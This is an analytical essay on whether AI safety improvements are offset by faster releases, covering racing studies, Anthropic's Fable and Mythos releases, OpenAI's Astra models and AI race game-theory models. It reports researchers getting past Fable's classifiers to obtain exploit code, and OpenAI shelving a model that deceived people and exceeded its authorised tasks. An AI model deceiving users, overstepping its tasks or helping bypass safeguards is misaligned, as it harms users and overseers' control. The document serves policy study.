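Racing provides cleaner data than public roads. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock car series, are all highly skilled, drive similar cars, rarely race in the wet, and must use their safety equipment. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 and found that reckless driving increased by about 2% when cars became 10% safer. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved, so the result doesn't come only from more reckless drivers joining the sport.

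Injuries still fell. If a driver's chance of injury in each crash drops by 10% and crashes become 2% more common, total injuries fall by about 8% (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918). The extra crashes offset roughly a fifth of the safety gain. A later study by Andrew Maness, summarised on the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), covered 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that recklessness rose by up to 3.8% for the same improvement. By the same arithmetic, a 3.8% rise would offset a little over a third of the gain.

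*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) examines a single large change in NASCAR, which *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (Ross, 2009) identifies as the HANS device, a restraint that protects a driver's head and neck. Pope and Tollison found strong evidence that accidents on the track became more common afterwards and that spectators and pit crews, who gained nothing from the device, faced more danger. This matters for any comparison with AI because it shows that a safety measure can increase the risk to others even when it makes its user safer overall.

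The largest offsetting effect comes from Formula One. According to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so drivers offset the whole safety gain by taking more risks.

Trammell suggests that offsetting is stronger in racing than on the road, and stronger on the road than in the air, because people differ in how far they are from their limit. Going slightly faster may win a driver the race, but it saves a commuter only a minute. The evidence broadly fits that order. Trammell also expects offsetting to be more than complete when people are far from their limit and value life without the risky activity. None of these racing studies found that for the drivers themselves, and the two larger NASCAR studies found far less offsetting. The studies are therefore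 strong evidence that offsetting exists, but weak evidence for the model's most alarming prediction, that it can be more than complete.

These studies may also partly measure race intensification rather than one person's choice between speed and safety, because drivers take risks to beat each other. A lone driver would have much less reason to respond to a safer car by driving more dangerously. The NASCAR figures may therefore be better evidence about rival developers than about a single developer.

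### What an AI study would have to observe

Studying AI accidents alone would repeat the mistake that Maheshri and Winston find in research based on police reports, which contain no information about drivers who avoided a crash. The comparable cases in AI are systems that a company decided not to train, held back for months or offered only to a few customers. A study of risk offsetting would need company records of these decisions, including:

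- the release date and the range of users that the company had planned before it learned of a new safeguard, and what it did afterwards;
- how dangerous the people who made the decision thought the system was, both before and after;
- the most capable system the company could have built or would have wanted to release, which shows whether caution was restraining it;
- any change in the company's own safety work, to separate offsetting from crowding out;
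- harm and near misses among people who don't use the product, who are in the position of the pedestrians and pit crews.

Such a study would also need a safeguard that reached some projects before others for reasons unrelated to their danger. Seat belt laws provided this variation because states adopted them at different times. Maheshri and Winston describe a newer example, in which carmakers added driver assistance to some versions of a car earlier than to otherwise identical ones. There are too few leading AI developers to compare in the way that states can be compared, but a single company makes many release decisions. Suppose that a company plans 40 product launches and draws lots to decide which 20 get a new pathogen filter first. If the launches with the filter go ahead after an average of four months and the others after six, the filter has brought release forward by about two months.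 To confirm that this is offsetting, the researchers would have to check that the filter hadn't also made the products quicker to build or more attractive to customers.

Such an experiment would miss the company's largest decisions, such as whether to begin training a much more powerful system, because a safeguard that exists anywhere in the company can influence them. It also couldn't measure the effect on survival. Researchers can't count existential catastrophes the way race officials count wrecks each season, so they would have to combine the change in release decisions with someone's estimate of the danger. They might also have to keep watching for a year or more, because the company could need that long to train the system that the safeguard had made acceptable. Until then, researchers would see only the safeguard's benefit.

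## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model released under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic published some of this information in 2026, when it released one model in two versions and explained why. The latest pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations must apply for it.

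Because the model is the same, direct reuse can't explain the difference in access. The safeguards don't add to the model's abilities and sometimes limit them. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The main explanations are therefore risk offsetting and product value, with competition as a background factor.

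### What the safeguards do

Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older, less capable Claude model usually answers it instead. Anthropic also trains Fable to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse in stored conversations.

Many requests are hard to classify, because a security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a program. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material, but honest users lose some legitimate help.

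When Anthropic launched the first version, Fable 5, in June, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performed about as well as Mythos. People offered a reward for breaking the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards finding one in a short test.

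### From limited to general release

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, in early April 2026. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. According to the model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests, Anthropic did not release the model generally because of the large increase in its capabilities. Anthropic hoped to offer similar capabilities to all users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

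Anthropic first tried new safeguards on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April. The safeguards automatically blocked high-risk cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic planned to use what it learned to prepare for a broad release of models like Mythos. It then explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) why the public still had to wait. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), a more optimistic announcement came in the days between the two.

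| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | What it said about general release |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Published Glasswing's first results | No company had strong enough safeguards |
| 28 May | Released Claude Opus 4.8 | It expected a release "in the coming weeks" |
| 2 June | Began adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing | It had yet to develop the necessary safeguards |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The safeguards were now robust enough |

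General release came about two months after Mythos Preview and a week after Anthropic had said that the necessary safeguards didn't exist. A week is hardly enough time to develop them from nothing. More likely, Anthropic had nearly finished them and was waiting for test results, or it became willing to accept the safeguards it already had.

### How far this was risk offsetting

Anthropic's stated reasons fit risk offsetting well. It considered one model too dangerous to release to everyone, developed safeguards, and then released a model of similar ability. A developer that didn't care about misuse could have released Mythos Preview in April. By its own account, Anthropic would have kept waiting if it had thought the safeguards were useless.

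How much of the safeguards' safety benefit the release offset depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 dangerous requests a month to a public model, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. If Anthropic would have released the model anyway, the safeguards cut successful requests from 10,000 to 100 a month. If it would have limited the model to approved organisations with no criminals among them, releasing it with safeguards raises the number from 0 to 100. Anthropic's statements in May and June suggest it would have restricted the model, at least for a while.

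Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In that case, waiting would have prevented 600 to 1,200 successful requests in the example before criminals could have used a rival's model. This makes the harm from early release smaller, but defenders could also have used those months to repair more software. They needed the time, since by 22 May the maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

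The classifiers mainly prevent misuse. They do much less to stop a model from deceiving its users or acting against their wishes, and a wider release exposes more people to that danger. Anthropic found little such behaviour in its tests, about as much as in Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. But if the tests missed something, solving the more visible problem of cyberattacks will have helped put a model with a hidden problem in front of more people, as Wei Dai's argument about obvious and obscure safety problems would lead us to expect.

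### How far it was product value

Buyers don't seem to want these safeguards for their own sake. Anthropic warned that blocked requests would frustrate some users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also cost the same ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), yet security teams apply for the less restricted version. Other customers may value a supplier that prevents misuse, but the prices are not evidence of that.

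The safeguards were still worth a lot to Anthropic, because they let it sell the model to the public. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, and wrote that its priority was to release the model safely "as soon as we could", even if that meant blocking too much. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. So Anthropic developed the safeguards partly because it wanted to release the model. Trammell's model leaves this out, because it assumes that outsiders do all the safety work.

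That investment makes the two routes hard to separate. Anthropic needed safeguards before a general release because it was being cautious, and it built them so quickly partly because of the sales it expected.

The limited release may also have had some product value. Keeping a product from most customers because it is too powerful is good publicity, whether or not the company intends it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes months of headlines that "teased" a model with extraordinary capabilities.

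Several other things changed between April and June:

- Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview and cost less than half as much to use, so the June launch wasn't simply the April model with a filter added.
- Anthropic may have been short of computing power. It planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity.
- Rivals were catching up, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to release its best model even if the safeguards had improved more slowly.

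### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone.

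Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The model was already finished and on sale, so this episode avoids some of the problems with the June launch.

However, the new classifier may have made little difference to the danger. When Anthropic tested the researchers' findings on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the safeguard mattered mostly because it satisfied the government. Redwood Research warns that this can happen when the pressure for safety comes from outside. The government might have been satisfied without the classifier, since Anthropic also promised it early access to future models and more help with testing.

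### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

A year earlier, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards without any visible delay. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections. They included classifiers for a narrow range of weapons questions and stronger security against theft of the model.

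Anthropic's policy didn't allow it to sell a model that needed these protections without them, so the protections may have allowed an earlier release. The model and the protections appeared on the same day, and an outsider can't tell which was ready first. Anthropic had published research on similar classifiers months earlier. If the classifiers were ready before the model, finishing them sooner would not have made the release any earlier.

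### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are clearer evidence of delay. On 7 August, it told the news site Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

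It also slowed training. OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set higher safety and security standards for them, and restarted one on 28 August. If the standards had been ready two weeks earlier, that run would probably have restarted earlier too. This is some of the best evidence that safety work can speed up development as well as release, although the same requirements caused the delay.

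Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying customers access within days. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September) reports that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had more trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised.

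GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). If OpenAI had repaired GPT-6.1 with a new alignment method, that method would have brought the release forward. If GPT-6.2 was a largely separate model that happened to pass, safety research might have contributed little to the timing. A company with no fear of catastrophe might also have shelved GPT-6.1 for commercial reasons, because a model that deceives customers and exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

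In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. If that is true, OpenAI is holding back for safety reasons, which offsetting requires. OpenAI benefits from appearing cautious, but the shelved model and the paused training make its statement more credible. They also weaken the objection that the industry shows no meaningful restraint.

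Anthropic took a different position that summer, insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is close to an explicit statement of the reasoning behind risk offsetting, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic would have slowed down without those measures. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares, and each had a reason to present its choice as the responsible one.

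### How users respond

Users can also offset safety gains by supervising an AI system less. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs on a user's computer, usually ask for permission before taking certain actions, but users can let them proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

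Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be just as safe. Some of the difference could also come from who keeps using the product, since people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session. These figures show that people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, but not how people respond when it becomes safer.

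Evidence about better protections is more limited. Anthropic has reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, an area of the computer where it can do little damage, reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. The company designed the sandbox to let the agent work with fewer interruptions, so most of this reduction was intended rather than a careless reaction to the safeguard. Permission requests also hadn't provided much protection before. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of them, and some of the actions users blocked were probably harmless.

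A better test would be to give the sandbox to some users at random and then look at risks it doesn't cover, such as mistakes in the code that users accept. If people with the sandbox checked that code less carefully, that would offset part of its benefit.

### What would settle the question

A company can release a model only when the last of several things is ready. These include the model itself, its safeguards, the computing power to run it and sometimes a government's permission. Better safeguards bring release forward only if they are what the company is waiting for. The following dates are invented:

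| | Waiting for safeguards | Waiting for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Model finished | 1 May | 1 May |
| Enough computing power | 20 May | 9 June |
| Safeguards pass their test | 9 June | 20 May |
| Release | 9 June | 9 June |
| Release if the safeguards had passed a week earlier | 2 June | 9 June |

An outsider who knows only the release date can't distinguish these cases. Anthropic's statements suggest that Fable 5's safeguards became ready between 2 and 9 June, but only internal records would show when everything else was ready.

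The company would also have to write its release criteria in advance. A standard such as "reliably prevent misuse" is so vague that a company under pressure can persuade itself it has met it. Anthropic's 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak would be stronger evidence if the company had publicly chosen that threshold in April. If it had, and the safeguards had met the threshold on 8 June with everything else already in place, a release the next day would strongly suggest that safety work had determined the timing. A release before the safeguards met the threshold would suggest that competition or money had determined it.

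The records should continue after launch, because a company can loosen a safeguard without announcing a new model. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update made Fable pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. For example, if the old classifier flagged 400 requests, 10 of them dangerous, the new one would flag 60. If those 60 include all 10 dangerous requests, Fable has become more useful without becoming more dangerous, but if they include only 8, the company has traded some safety for usefulness. The 85% figure is the same in both cases, so companies need to publish how many dangerous requests their classifiers miss as well as how many harmless ones they flag.

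### Remedies

Secrecy would not prevent this kind of acceleration, because Anthropic built the safeguards for its own model. A more promising remedy is a release condition that becomes stricter as safeguards improve. In the earlier example, a company receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month. If it may let no more than 100 succeed, safeguards that stop 99% just meet the limit. With better safeguards that stop 99.8%, only 20 succeed, so the company could expand access until it received 50,000 dangerous requests a month and 100 succeeded again. Lowering the limit to 20 would preserve the whole safety gain, while lowering it to 60 would let access triple and still reduce harm by 40%.

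Under the stricter version, a company gains nothing from a better safeguard, so it has less reason to build one or to admit that it has one. Anthropic put extra people on its safeguards because success would let it release Fable. Lowering the limit only partway keeps some of that incentive. Another option is to publish a schedule of stricter limits in advance, so that a company can't keep its own limit loose by delaying safety work. The limit should also cover more than misuse. Otherwise, a better filter could justify releasing a model whose own behaviour nobody has tested properly.

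A waiting period between finishing the safeguards and releasing the model would give outsiders time to test them. Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards within a few days of the launch, so a month's wait might well have exposed the problem before release. But a wait of fixed length wouldn't stop safety work from speeding up release, because finishing the safeguards a week sooner would still allow the model to be released a week sooner. To prevent this, the company would have to set an earliest release date that doesn't move when the safeguards are finished early.

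## Rival developers who share a safety breakthrough

If a company commits not to release a system before a certain date, a competitor may release one first. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for exploring competition over AI, describes a puzzle that this kind of rivalry creates. In it, safety researchers find a way to make many AI systems act as people intend with little loss of performance, and they explain it to every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

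The puzzle illustrates the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out in a 2022 working paper. Everyone in the puzzle has the same knowledge and uses it correctly, so neither secrecy nor overconfidence can explain the result.

### Why the risk can stay the same

The model starts with a curve showing the highest performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. Each company can keep the added safety or trade it for performance, and a company that keeps all of it may lose to one that doesn't.

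In an invented example, two companies compete for one prize, and each chooses its performance, p. A company's chance of winning is its p divided by the sum of both companies' p. The winner's system avoids a catastrophe with probability e^(−p/S), where S is the safety knowledge that both companies share. Each company considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, so it maximises its chance of winning multiplied by its chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins.

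When two companies have equal performance p, a 1% increase in one company's performance raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% and lowers its chance of survival by about p/S%, where S is safety knowledge. Both companies stop raising performance when these two effects are equal, at p = S/2. The chance of survival is then e^(−1/2), or 61%, whatever the value of S. If safety knowledge doubles, both companies double their performance and the risk doesn't change. With three companies, the chance of survival is 51%, again whatever the value of S.

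A company with no rival would win the prize at any level of performance and would have no reason to give up safety. The speed-up in this example is therefore race intensification, even though each company's decision looks like ordinary risk offsetting. In practice the two usually occur together, because a company wants a better product even when it has no rival.

As with Trammell's single developer, safety improvements reduce risk once companies reach their capability limit. Suppose neither company can raise p above 1. As S rises from 1 to 2, performance doubles and the chance of survival stays at 61%. Performance can't rise further after that, so the chance of survival rises to 78% at S = 4. If companies are still well below their limit, a small safety improvement may therefore not reduce risk at all, and only a very large one is sure to.

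Total risk can even rise, but only under two conditions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice: the safety improvement works at every level of performance, and a particular kind of formula determines who wins. For example, if the chance of winning depends on the difference between the companies' performance rather than the ratio, a small lead can be worth as much at high performance as at low. Companies may then hold back completely while safety knowledge is poor and go to their limit once it improves. In Trammell's model of a single developer, total risk rises under much broader conditions, so the two models differ on how often safety work backfires.

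The model leaves out direct reuse by assuming that a safety improvement doesn't help researchers raise the capability limit. If it did, companies at the limit would lose some of the safety gain, though probably less than companies far below it would.

Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that skimp on precautions to build the first AI. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. A small change to the model shows that rivalry doesn't always cancel a safety gain. If two hostile teams don't know how capable they are, and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a breakthrough then cuts the performance lost to every precaution by a third, the chance of disaster falls to 25% and the teams' performance doesn't change.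 The breakthrough also reduces what a team gains by dropping a precaution. Its effect therefore depends on whether it makes going a little faster more tempting, as well as on how much safer it makes existing systems.

### Rivals who can wait for each other

Companies in these models choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any moment and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about safety research.

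Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, which is less than 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm rises above it, both firms risk a catastrophe that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together.

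Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level at the threshold advance along it at speed g. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader waits unless waiting would reduce its payoff too much.

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Pacing is then an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is what both firms gain from racing together instead of pacing together. Racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. This second cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down while its rival races gives up its own growth and suffers from the rival's growth anyway. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, with a hazard of 0.4 per unit of time:

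| Speed of the safety threshold (g) | Lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium | Highest hazard at which racing is an equilibrium | Equilibria at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing only |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less speed. It also speeds up AI. When g rises from 0.7 to 0.9, firms that were already pacing advance almost 30% faster, and the risk stays at zero. These firms behave like a developer with a fixed risk tolerance of zero, advancing as fast as safety research allows. Racing firms can't speed up in response because they are already at full speed.

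Whether enough safety research ends the race, as it does in the last row of the table, depends on how the hazard grows with capability. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to a firm's distance above the threshold, faster safety research may never remove the racing equilibrium. It also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the danger is small. With the α and β in the table and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of capability above the threshold. If it rises by less than 2, pacing is never an equilibrium. A steep enough rise does remove the racing equilibrium, but it also means more danger at any given distance above the threshold.

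When both equilibria exist, the firms' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it makes slowing down a mistake for a firm that distrusts its rival. Safety research can therefore make restraint possible in this situation without leading the firms to choose it.

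The no-risk result also depends on both firms knowing where the threshold is. If they overestimate what safety researchers have achieved, they will advance together at capability levels that are already dangerous. A leader that starts far above the threshold may never wait, because safety research would take too long to catch up.

### How much faster does competition make AI?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race numerically over a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three equal labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any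 lab destroys the value of all three.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises the labs' joint payoff. That payoff excludes consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt.

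Racing labs go faster for two reasons. First, finishing earlier helps a lab win the prize from its rivals, an effect Gan calls the contest. The labs as a group gain nothing from this, since one of them will win the prize anyway. Second, each lab counts only its own third of the hazard that its research creates. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. For a racing lab, the reduction must be at least 8.3 points. Counting only a third of the hazard accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest accounts for 7.5.

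How much of the extra risk comes from each reason is harder to say, because each makes the other stronger. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Gan therefore removes the two in both orders, and repeats the exercise with a lower chance of catastrophe:

| Contest's share of the extra risk from racing | If racing carries a 75% risk | If racing carries a 25% risk |
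|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest is the larger cause if AI is very dangerous, and the unshared hazard is the larger cause if AI is less dangerous. This matters for remedies because making each lab liable for all the damage it causes would deal with the unshared hazard, but the labs would still compete for the prize.

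Gan also varies how much safety researchers learn in a month, which is the closest the model comes to a shared safety breakthrough. The takeoff lengths in the middle of the table follow from Gan's formula:

| Productivity of safety research (1 = baseline) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 14.6 months | 89% |
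| 1 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% |

Better safety research first slows the race and then speeds it up. When safety researchers learn very little, a lab has almost no reason to give them more time. As they learn faster, delay becomes more valuable, and the labs slow down. Eventually so little danger remains that extra time is worth less again, and the labs speed up. Above the baseline, labs offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain by racing faster, compared with all of it in the puzzle.

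Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches artificial general intelligence. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well try to win.

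In their model, giving every firm more money always brings powerful AI sooner, but it raises the risk of catastrophe only when there are many firms. When there are few, the firms spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. This complicates the usual worry about product value, because revenue from a trusted product could both speed up AI and make it safer.

These models also differ on how much one careful company can achieve alone. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts its research share to 0.06% leads its rivals to cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.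 An agreement that covers safety measures but not speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, does not stop companies from competing on speed.

### What Gan's figures can't show

The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% risk, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether real companies face one that strong.

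For some plausible inputs, Gan's calibration fails because no contest strength fits. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. A rapid takeoff, which those surveys don't assume, should make the risk higher, but many researchers would probably still choose a figure below 12%.

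The 69-month figure is even less reliable as a forecast. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months however slowly the labs go, so it would grow almost 3,000-fold in that time. In the model, the labs do almost no capability research at first because they can do it later with far more computing power. If slower research also discouraged investors from paying for new data centres, the best common rule could be very different. Real labs, unlike Gan's, could also change their research share as the danger grew.

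### Publishing findings or keeping them secret

One of Gan's results conflicts with a remedy for direct reuse. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would share a single frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research would therefore weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner, just as a common rule does. In the model, the labs voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

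People who worry about direct reuse usually recommend keeping useful findings from developers instead of sharing them. But a secret can give its owner a lead, and Gan's labs are racing for a lead. A lab with a year's head start over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Distinguishing who keeps the secret resolves much of the conflict. If a university researcher finds a way to make training cheaper and tells no developer, no company gains a lead or can reuse the finding. But a company that keeps its own finding secret slows its rivals and also has a stronger reason to look for more.

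In Gan's model, labs slow down because they know they will have to share everything they discover in future. A safety researcher who publishes one useful method while companies continue to hide theirs gives every company something to reuse without slowing the race. Restricted sharing can therefore still be the better choice for an individual researcher who can't change what companies publish.

Even a rule that applied to every company would fall short of Gan's ideal. A delay of a few months before publication would bring back some of the competition, and companies could do their best work in private. Foreign rivals and criminals, whom Gan's model leaves out, would also read the findings. Companies with more chips could use a shared finding sooner than others.

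Partial openness might make the race worse by narrowing the gap between rivals without making them equal partners. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models subsidies for computing power. In their model, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both developers to cut corners if safety becomes much harder as performance rises. Helping the stronger one is often better, because a developer with a comfortable lead can be more careful.

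A more promising compromise is for a company to reveal how capable its models are but not how it built them. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm can develop AI secretly for a time L before its rival sees the results, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L by racing. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. They suggest giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, so that rivals would learn of a sudden advance early. An evaluator's report that a model can now do a week of engineering work contains little that another developer could reuse.

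Armstrong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about this kind of information. For the two hostile teams described earlier, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams learn how capable each of them is. The leader sees that its rival is close behind and drops precautions to stay ahead. But the teams in that model make only one decision and can't reward each other for restraint. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Information about rivals therefore seems most useful when companies can still respond by slowing down together.

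### Do people respond to risk or to falling behind?

All these conclusions depend on how competitors behave, which one experiment has tested with real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

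In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and immediately paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a bonus worth £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

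| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often than those in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But the researchers added this group later, and it differed in other ways. For example, 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

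If we take the gap at face value, riskier play in the 10% group offset only about 3% of the safety gain. At the average rates of Unsafe play, a winner's risk of a setback was about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If people in the 10% group had played as cautiously as those in the 60% group, their risk would have been 5.6%.

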